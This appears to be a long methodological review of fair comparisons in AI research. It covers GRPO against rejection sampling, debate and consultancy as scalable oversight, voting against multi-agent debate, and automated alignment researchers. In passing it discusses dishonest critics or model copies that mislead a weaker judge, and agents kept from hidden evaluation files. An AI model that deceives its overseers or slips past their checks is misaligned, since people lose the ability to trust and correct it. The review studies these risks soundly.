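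Using the same length limit for every model also affected the comparison. Any answer not finished within 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's models wrote longer answers and hit the limit more often. Even if every cut-off RFT answer were right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer, harder problems, the limit cut off 20 to 55 percent of GRPO's answers, so Chaudhry drew no conclusion from that set. Doubling the limit at test time raised GRPO's lead on the curated prompts to 15.0 points on the ordinary test and 11.5 on the harder one, but it also let GRPO's model use more inference compute.

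### Filtering, fresh samples and the reward

RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would let it recover most of GRPO's advantage. The result gives no sign that curation helps RFT, but it doesn't establish that curation hurts, because re-running the same model on another machine changed the score by nearly as much (up to 2.3 points). Curation may not have helped because RFT keeps only correct responses, so prompts that produce none already drop out of its training data.

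GRPO also differs from RFT in that it always samples from the latest model. To test how much this matters, Chaudhry ran RFT in three rounds on the curated prompts, sampling in the second and third rounds from the model produced by the previous round. This iterated version scored 70.1 percent, closing about 30 percent of the gap (3.2 of 10.9 points). But it also trained on 18 percent more responses than single-round RFT, and the 3.2-point gain is not much larger than the variation between machines.

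The other 7.7 points reflect several differences combined. GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared answers within a group, updated the model it sampled from 300 times instead of three, used a learning rate five times as high and had 37 percent more rollouts. Chaudhry's design doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

Two further runs tested whether the correctness reward mattered at all. They used the GRPO recipe on the mixed prompts but changed what earned a reward:

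| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 67.3% |
| Correct answer | 78.7% |
| Any complete answer in a recognised format | 63.7% |
| Random, with a 50 percent chance | 47.7% |

A random-reward control is worth including because random rewards have produced large gains elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which random rewards raised the maths score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. It could complete 54.6 percent of them when given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent. Without the control, a researcher could have credited the correctness reward with the whole 29.1 points.

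Chaudhry ran each control only once, but the differences from the correctness reward are far too large to be seed noise. When the models sampled answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, the format reward alone raised accuracy from the base model's 42.5 percent to 60.3 percent. RFT raised it to between 51.2 and 54.4 percent, so its apparent gain of 9 to 12 points could have come entirely from learning to finish and format an answer.

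### What 64 attempts by the base model show

Given 64 attempts at each of 100 of the test problems, the base model found the correct answer at least once for 98.0 percent of them. The GRPO models did so for 95.7 to 96.7 percent, which is not a meaningful difference with 100 problems. GRPO had made the model much more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, without enlarging the set of problems it could solve.

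*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this argument earlier for a range of models and tests. Chaudhry's result supports it only weakly, because the base model left just two problems unsolved, so GRPO could add at most two. Each answer is a single integer, so the base model may also have guessed some of them correctly.

Harder tests leave more room for improvement. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 attempts at each problem in a maths set. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems that a model solved at least once by 0.5 percentage points on average. A version that first trained the model on a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability raised that share by 9.8 points. A teacher wrote those solutions, so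 the gain reflects new information as well as a better order of training.

The base model's 98 percent isn't directly comparable to GRPO's 79 percent, because a developer would still need a way to pick the right answer from the 64 attempts. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that repeated sampling alone doesn't provide one. For safety, reliability is often the goal anyway, since a model that can refuse a dangerous request but does so in only one attempt out of three isn't safe.

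### When rejection sampling came close to GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, reached a different result with a form of rejection sampling called RAFT. These are average scores on three maths benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

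RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, like RFT. It also corrects for how the model has changed since generating the answers and limits the size of each update. Its gap to GRPO was 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other.

Xiong and colleagues used a much stronger baseline than Chaudhry's. It sampled from the current model at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems instead of 100, and they tuned every method. The two results are compatible because Chaudhry never tested a version of RFT that resamples at every step. GRPO clearly beat fine-tuning on a single batch of old samples but only slightly beat fine-tuning on fresh ones.

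The Qwen result has a weakness of its own, because this is the model that improved so much with random rewards. Almost any reward might have produced much of the rise from 23.6 to 56 percent, which would make different methods look alike. This is less of a concern because the methods ranked similarly on LLaMA.

Theory also gives a reason to expect similar results. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) showed that when the reward depends only on whether a response is right or wrong, and every token in the response gets the same advantage, GRPO's objective reduces to a weighted form of repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples. In their experiments, this simpler method performed comparably to GRPO, but it used incorrect samples as well as correct ones, so it was closer to GRPO than RFT is.

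Xiong and colleagues also tested what GRPO adds to REINFORCE. In their version of REINFORCE, a wrong answer has a reward of −1, so training on a prompt with only wrong answers makes all of them less likely. Dropping those prompts produced the largest improvement, and the team credits GRPO's advantage mainly to this filter. But subtracting the group's average reward also cancels the effect of all-wrong prompts, and doing only that did not improve the reward, which fits poorly with their conclusion.

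How much reinforcement learning adds also depends on the training that came before it. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs. On the less familiar of two test sets, SFT on 1,200 correct solutions raised the score by 51.5 points, and GRPO after SFT added 0.33. Comparing the finished model with the base model would have credited GRPO with the whole pipeline's 51.8-point gain. The GRPO run had only 60 steps and one seed, and SFT had the benefit of perfect solutions. GRPO may also have had little to learn from, because it relies on differences in score between samples, and after SFT the model often made the same mistake in every sample.

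### What each unit suits and hides

No unit is right for every comparison. The choice depends on which resource is scarce and what the researcher wants to claim.

| Unit | Suits | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOPs | Comparisons across different hardware | Idle chips, slow memory, and data-writing compute that nobody counted |
| Tokens | Varying the content of training text for one model | Repeated passes, and whether the model read, wrote or trained on each token |
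| Rollouts | Methods that learn from a model's own attempts | The length of each attempt and how many the method uses |
| Prompts | What two methods can learn from the same problems | The number of examples per prompt |
| Human labels | Projects in which people's time is the limit | The quality, difficulty and price of each label |
| Wall-clock time | Projects with a deadline | The number of chips and the quality of the code |
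| Money | A developer's decision about what to buy | Changes in prices, and who was paying for what |
| Inference cost | Systems with many users | The cost of training and tuning |

KL divergence is missing because, as the comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning showed, equal KL does not mean equal optimisation.

Rankings of models can reverse when the measure of efficiency changes. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared several designs of language model. A Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer but still has to do the computation for each layer, so it looked efficient by parameter count and inefficient by FLOPs. A Switch Transformer looked inefficient by parameter count but efficient by FLOPs, because it has many parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. In image recognition, dividing pictures into larger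 patches gave one model 10 percent more parameters but cut its FLOPs by a factor of 84 and its running time by a factor of 65.

A compute-matched comparison can be unfair. Dehghani and colleagues describe one in which researchers shrank the baseline, a language model called BERT, until it used no more compute than their new design. The shrunken BERT had 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while the new design had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Nobody would choose such a small model in practice, so beating it was weak evidence for the new design. When no single match is fair, Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting several.

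Comparing runs by time can also favor a different run than comparing them by rollouts. In one experiment in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), doubling the number of samples per step without adjusting the learning rate increased the samples needed to reach the same score by 67 percent. The model still needed 17 percent fewer steps, so the larger batch could finish sooner if each step took only slightly longer. Measuring in GPU-hours, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does, removes the advantage of adding chips, but the result still depends on the type of chip and the software.

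When humans label the data, money can matter more than compute. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, measured budgets in annotated examples because annotation cost far more than their fine-tuning runs. They found that 5,000 examples, with a quarter used for SFT and the rest for preference training, did about as well on several tasks as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. Equal numbers of examples can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

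In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) held spending equal instead. They estimated that a human preference label costs $1.30 and an AI-generated label for a conversation costs about 1 cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human labels or about 98,000 synthetic ones. For helpfulness, synthetic labels did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000, but two of three models trained on $13,000 of human labels beat the best result from synthetic labels. For summarisation, human labels never matched synthetic ones. A comparison with equal numbers of labels would not have shown these differences, but the dollar comparison depends on the price of human labels, which comes from a different project's payments to crowdworkers.

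### When training once becomes cheaper than sampling every time

Whether training or best-of-n sampling costs less depends on the number of queries. Let C be the cost of the extra training, g the cost of generating one answer and s the cost of scoring one. After Q queries, the totals are

Trained model: C + Qg

Best-of-n: Qn(g + s)

Setting them equal and solving for Q gives the break-even point:

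Q = C / ((n − 1)g + ns)

Suppose n is 16, scoring an answer takes a fifth as much compute as generating one (s = 0.2g), and training takes as much as generating a million answers (C = 1,000,000g). Best-of-n then uses 15g + 3.2g = 18.2g more compute per query than the trained model, so the extra compute equals the compute used for training after about 55,000 queries. With n = 4 this would take about 263,000 queries, and with n = 64 about 13,000.

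The formula assumes that both systems give equally good answers of equal length. If training makes answers k times as long, n − 1 becomes n − k. GRPO tends to lengthen answers somewhat. Doubling the length barely matters when n is 16, raising the break-even point to about 58,000 queries. When n is 4, it rises from 263,000 to 357,000.

C should include failed runs and tuning, but not a reward model that both systems need. It also depends on the price of compute. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) estimates that a token can cost about ten times as much when a user is waiting for the answer. If training runs at the cheaper rate, C falls to 100,000g and the break-even point falls to about 5,500 queries.

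Other researchers have used the same kind of calculation. *ML-Agent* (2025) puts the cost of collecting examples, SFT and reinforcement learning for one agent at $322.81, which the agent typically recovers within a few thousand runs. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) shows that the break-even point depends heavily on the baseline. Its method for deciding how many answers to sample breaks even after about 7,000 queries when compared with a system that always samples the maximum, but after 14,000 when compared with one that always samples the best fixed number.

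Chaudhry's numbers allow a rough estimate of when GRPO would use less total compute than repeated sampling on the counting task. Training on a response takes about three times the compute of generating it, so generating and training on 19,200 GRPO rollouts takes about 77,000g, where g is the compute for generating one response. Eight samples from the base model and a perfect selector would get about 80 percent of the answers right, close to what the GRPO model trained on mixed prompts achieves in one attempt. If selection takes 0.2g per sample, as before, GRPO uses less total compute after about 8,900 queries. A real selector would make mistakes and need more samples to do as well, so GRPO would reach that point after fewer queries.

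## Judge access, model strength and token budgets in debate experiments

A program could check every answer in the counting task, but many questions that matter for safety have no such check, and the model answering them may know more than its supervisors. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge, a person or a model, can reliably supervise a stronger model. Researchers test oversight methods on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, then count how often the judge gets them right.

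Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent can point out its flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help.

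A judge may do better with debate for reasons other than hearing opposing arguments. The debaters may have read a text that the judge can't see, they may be stronger models than the judge, and two debaters use more compute than one adviser.

### Evidence from a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judges chose between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Only the advisers, played by GPT-4-Turbo, could read the stories. They could quote from the text, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

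| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, and two debaters write more than a single consultant does, so length could have confounded the comparison. Khan and colleagues therefore allowed 900 words in each condition over three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument for each debater and 300 for the consultant.

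The first and last rows measure the value of access to the story. The share of that value which a method recovers is

gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without the story) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without it)

For the model judge, this is about 63 percent for debate and 13 percent for consultancy. Debate was therefore a good substitute for reading the story, but giving the judge the story worked better.

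Another experiment suggests that the model judge's accuracy came mostly from the quotations. The judge was much more accurate when the debaters could use only quotations than when they could also argue, and it was less accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations made it easier to defend the wrong answer.

The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74 percent of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In 67 percent of the debate mistakes, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. An opponent helps because it can produce the passage that a lone adviser leaves out, but this advantage depends on there being a hidden passage that settles the question.

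Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, it did worse than the best single-model method on all but TruthfulQA. Debates by GPT-4 didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either.

### Nine tasks, with and without hidden articles

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the role of access more widely, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions and one task with images, gave the judge and debaters the same information. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares debate with direct answering by a judge that had no article.

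| Judge | Tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the tasks with an article, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than alone. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 19 percent of the time.

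But debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. A study that used only consultancy as a baseline could therefore report that debate helps on all of them, even though the judge would often have done as well with no help.

Training may also have put debate at a disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers mostly train and select models for answering questions directly, and judging a debate is further from that training. Fine-tuning the judges to evaluate debates would show how much this matters.

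### Advisers who have to defend a false answer

Consultancy was a weak baseline in both studies because the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Let a be the judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for the correct answer, b its accuracy when the adviser argues for the wrong one, and q the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the correct answer. Then

accuracy in consultancy = q·a + (1 − q)·b

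When the adviser is assigned an answer to defend, that answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. In open consultancy, an idea from Fabien Roger, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues let the model choose, it picked the correct answer on 88 percent of questions with an article, 84 percent of other text questions and 71 percent of questions with images. A judge who always agreed would be right at the same rates.

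Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time when the adviser is right, and 30 percent of the time when the adviser is wrong. Its accuracy is 60 percent in assigned consultancy and 83 percent in open consultancy with q at 0.88. If the same judge scored 76 percent with debate, debate would be 16 points better than the first baseline and 7 points worse than the second. (These accuracies are invented, apart from q.)

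Assigning answers is still useful because it gives a study as many false arguments as true ones and simulates a worst case in which human feedback can't tell right from wrong. Weighting a and b equally also prevents a judge from scoring well just by agreeing with the adviser. But Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at catching wrong answers the adviser had chosen than wrong answers it had been assigned, probably because a strong model makes its own mistakes on harder questions. Assigning answers therefore makes false advice more common than usual, but also easier to detect.

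Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate for comparison with open consultancy. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other must oppose it. On questions that came with an article, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with open debate.

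However, overall accuracy does not show debate's main advantage. When the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in open debate than in open consultancy. Judges in open debate were also somewhat more likely to reject correct answers. That trade-off could be worthwhile in training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

### People who would have done better by deferring

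A judge who always accepts the model's answer provides no oversight but is a useful baseline. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They chose the questions so that an OpenAI model's initial answers were right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that the model was mostly right.

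People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model, a gain of 16 points. But accepting the model's initial answer every time would have scored 75 percent, so people's own judgement made the result slightly worse than using the model's answers alone.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, which was not a significant improvement. But they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The arguments may have helped them spot errors, or may just have made them trust the model less in general.

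The results fit the second explanation at least as well. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and the study found no significant evidence that they resisted wrong answers more selectively than the other group did. Their stated confidence was also less accurate. A method that only makes judges more sceptical will look good on a test of mostly wrong answers and bad on a test of mostly right ones.

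Another useful control for debate is to show the judge a case for each answer without letting the two sides respond to each other. Any further gain from debate then has to come from the exchange between the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a similar baseline called double consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues describe as the strongest baseline in that study.

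Arnesen and colleagues also trained the advisers, which most debate studies don't do. On questions about long texts, judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge didn't produce this improvement, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result. However, this was again a reading task, where debaters can help by finding evidence.

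### Stronger critics and weaker judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both the hidden text and the forced falsehoods. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The judge sees the whole problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acts as a critic and can agree or disagree with the proposer.

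The study doesn't use accuracy as its main score, because a judge can get high accuracy by approving nearly everything. It uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2 · true positives / (2 · true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 80 percent of solutions are correct and the judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 80 percent. Its F1 is 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

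Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. The table also shows how often each model solved the problems alone and, for a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, how often the judge checked the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the solution (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
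| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

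The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. A large gap in ability between the two models was not enough to produce a gain, since the pair with the largest gap among those tested on code gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain: the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does from the problem and solution alone, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained. For the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge alone. Once a critic had spoken, the judge checked solutions much less often and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them.

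Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairs, so the data can't show whether the failure of one alone would prevent a gain. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. With so few, a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten. They also looked at other measures that didn't predict the gains, such as how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them, and looking at several measures makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

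The critic also adds a stronger model to the debate condition. In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict directly and get nearly the same score. A developer would keep the judge because the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would protect against one that did.

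### A better prompt for the baseline

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depended heavily on the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution. Elasky and colleagues removed these and some related guidance, then repeated the test. They also replaced the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had acted as proposer and critic. The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

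| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35 billion, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122 billion, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122 billion, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

(Some gains differ slightly from the scores shown because of rounding.)

Debate scored between 83.3 and 84.7 in every row, while consultancy, the baseline, ranged from 69.2 to 82.0, so almost all the variation in the gain came from the baseline. About half of the 14-point gain disappeared when the smaller judge was given a more suitable prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They didn't try the simpler prompt on the logic puzzles, so those gains might also shrink.

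The remaining 7.3 points are highly significant, and a developer can't always get a stronger judge. If the model being supervised is the strongest available, the smaller judge's results are the relevant ones. With a critic, the smaller judge did at least as well as the larger judge did in consultancy.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Elasky and colleagues removed all later speeches and found no significant change in the three successful pairs, where the judge reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. A single critique therefore seems to be enough at test time, though these results don't show whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

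Debate also uses more compute than consultancy, because two models speak instead of one. To control for this, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. Unlike in the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, both consultants could defend the same answer. The score rose from 69.5 to 71.7 on the larger Qwen pair, which was not significant, and fell significantly on the smaller pair, from 69.4 to 63.8.

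Elasky and colleagues describe this control as preliminary. It covers only code, and debate had helped only one of the two pairs. The comparison is also with one consultant, so it doesn't directly test debate against two consultants. However, 71.7 is far below debate's 83.3 on nearly the same problems.

Debate without rebuttals is a more convincing control for the number of model calls. It needs two calls, one for the solution and one for the critique, while full consultancy needs a third because it has two speeches. With the simpler prompt, debate without rebuttals scored 84.7 and full consultancy scored 77.4. The critic's gain therefore didn't require more calls, though one critique could use more tokens than two speeches if the critic reasons at length.

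### Multi-agent debate and majority voting

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method that has no judge. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. No model has to defend an assigned side, and the aim is to improve accuracy, not to supervise a stronger model.

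The natural baseline is to sample the same number of answers independently and take a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.7. The majority of three independent samples is right 78 percent of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90 percent of the time. Sampling more answers can therefore produce a large gain without any discussion.

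*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, made this comparison for reasoning tasks. As Kenton and colleagues report, it found that debate did no better than majority voting with the same number of responses. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation, modelling debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. If pₜ is an agent's probability of giving the correct answer in round t, then

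E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ

In this model, reading other agents' answers may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but the two effects cancel on average, so all of the gain comes from the vote.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this on 23 open models with up to 109 billion parameters. In the main comparison, three copies of a model debated for three rounds, which takes nine responses. The baseline took a majority vote over nine independent responses from the same model. These are the average accuracies on 100 questions per task:

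| Task | One response | Three agents, three rounds | Nine independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

On average, debate scored 4.0 points higher than a single response but 0.4 points lower than nine votes. The only significant difference between debate and voting was on common-sense questions, where voting did better.

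The discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled, with agents changing from wrong to right in 7.6 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 percent. But an agent that simply adopts the majority's answer will usually improve if the majority is usually right. This raises the agents' average accuracy without improving on the result of a majority vote.

Rounds after the second added little accuracy. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy averaged 84.6 percent with a vote after the first round and 87.2 percent with a vote after the second, then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 percent through the fifth. The second-round gain may not be due to discussion, because that round also doubled the number of responses.

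### Equal output, unequal reading

Comparing nine debate responses with nine baseline responses matches the number of rollouts and nearly matches the number of generated tokens, since debate generated 1.06 times as many. But debate used 3.4 times as many tokens when counting both what the models read and what they wrote, because agents have to read one another's responses in each round after the first. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

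Debate therefore used about 3.4 times as much compute, or less if the software stored processed text for reuse. Matching total tokens would have given the baseline roughly 30 votes instead of nine. The extra votes might not have helped much, but they would have made the comparison a stricter test of debate.

A comparison can also be unfair to one method even when token budgets are equal. In some debates, the transcript filled the model's context window and left no room for an answer, and the scoring program counted the empty response as wrong. In one matched comparison, debate initially trailed voting by 1.84 points. After Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected cases with larger context windows, the gap was 0.06 points.

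On a set of very hard science questions, a different limit favoured debate. Debate scored 3.2 points higher than voting across the 23 models, but the software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens per response instead of 40,960. Independent responses often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debaters in later rounds could build on one another's work. With the full allowance, debate scored 0.6 points lower than voting, within the margin of error.

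Debate sometimes beat a matched vote. Ferreira and colleagues made teams of five from four different models, using the weakest twice. With these teams, debate beat fifteen votes from the same models by 2.8 points on MMLU (95 percent interval 0.9 to 4.6). This was the only significant win for debate among 20 combinations of team type and task. If debate and voting were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such win would be about 40 percent. Three-model teams with only strong models also did better with debate, by 0.44 points.

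Most of these models are small, and larger ones may make better use of discussion. Voting also can't correct an error that most of the samples share, and this limit matters more for oversight than for school maths. If a model gives the wrong answer 70 percent of the time, the majority of nine votes is wrong 90 percent of the time. Copies of a dishonest model could all tell the same lie. Majority voting is therefore a good control for the benefit of extra samples, but it can't replace a judge who might catch an error that all the copies share.

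In debate experiments, extra compute doesn't always help the baseline. Khan and colleagues drew 16 samples for every argument and kept the most persuasive one, so three rounds took 96 samples in debate and 48 in consultancy. Doubling the consultant's samples would probably not have closed the gap, because judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the model judge raised its accuracy by 4 points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. So debate's extra samples probably don't explain its advantage over assigned consultancy in that study.

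### Conditions for a fair oversight comparison

A fair test of debate would use the same questions and the same judge in each of these conditions:

1. The judge answers alone, both with and without any source text.
2. The judge accepts the stronger model's answer without looking at it.
3. One adviser defends the answer it believes.
4. Two advisers make the case for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments.
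5. A critic comments once on the stronger model's answer.
6. Two debaters respond to each other over several rounds.

Comparing a judge who hears one adviser with automatic acceptance of that adviser's answer shows whether the judge adds anything to the stronger model. Comparing two separate advisers with a debate shows whether the exchange helps, provided that the advisers and debaters defend the same pair of answers and write the same amount. If there is a source text, the judge's score with full access to it shows how much of the problem is missing information.

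The researchers would need to tune the judge's prompt separately for each condition, on questions outside the test set. They should report model calls, generated tokens and total tokens, and check how often each condition hits a length limit. They should also report the critic's own verdict, since the critic may be stronger than the judge.

The debaters also need to be good at defending false answers. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often concede when they have to argue for something false, which makes the judge's work too easy. The researchers tried to reduce these concessions by choosing plausible wrong answers. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, which is a stronger test because it rewards a model for making the best case it can.

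Finally, the study needs enough questions that the stronger model gets wrong, and it should report accuracy on those separately. Kenton and colleagues had 384 questions with a hidden article, and the stronger model got about 46 of them (12 percent) wrong. If a judge catches half of 46 errors, the 95 percent margin of error on that rate is about 14 points. To measure a difference between two methods to within 5 points, a study would need about 770 such errors if the two methods' results were independent. At the same error rate, that takes about 6,400 questions, though testing both methods on the same questions could reduce the number.

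## Equal training budgets and unequal search: automated alignment researchers

Majority voting and best-of-n sampling use extra attempts when a model answers a question. Researchers can also use extra attempts earlier, by trying many versions of a method and reporting the best-scoring one. AI agents make this kind of search easy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents invent and test training methods for ten alignment failures, then compared the results with ideas from human researchers. Every method got the same training budget, but the agents tried about 150 methods per failure, while the humans submitted each idea once and never saw a result.

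### Rules for the agents

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. They shared a survey of the literature, a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) and received a score. Several rules applied:

- Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip.
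- The training data could not come from the agent, from any other frontier model or from any model larger than the one in training.
- The data could not include benchmark questions. Agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test examples.
- The agent had to describe the method in a short paper before training. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons to fit the result.
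- The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following.
- One more benchmark per failure stayed hidden, in files that the agents had no permission to read.

A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code and enforced the data rules before training began.

The ban on data from stronger models removes most of the teacher-strength confound that affects AI feedback. In 74 percent of the methods, the target model wrote some of its own training data. But 88 percent of the methods used public data sets, and one of these was UltraChat, whose conversations ChatGPT wrote. Some training data may therefore have included text from a stronger model, although some methods took only the prompts from public data. The ban also doesn't cover the design of the methods. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the training objectives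 and wrote the templates, and the study set out to measure this contribution.

The capability check uses such small tests that a method fails only if its score drops by more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but these methods still passed. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said that the methods preserved general capability, and the later version says they "largely" preserved it.

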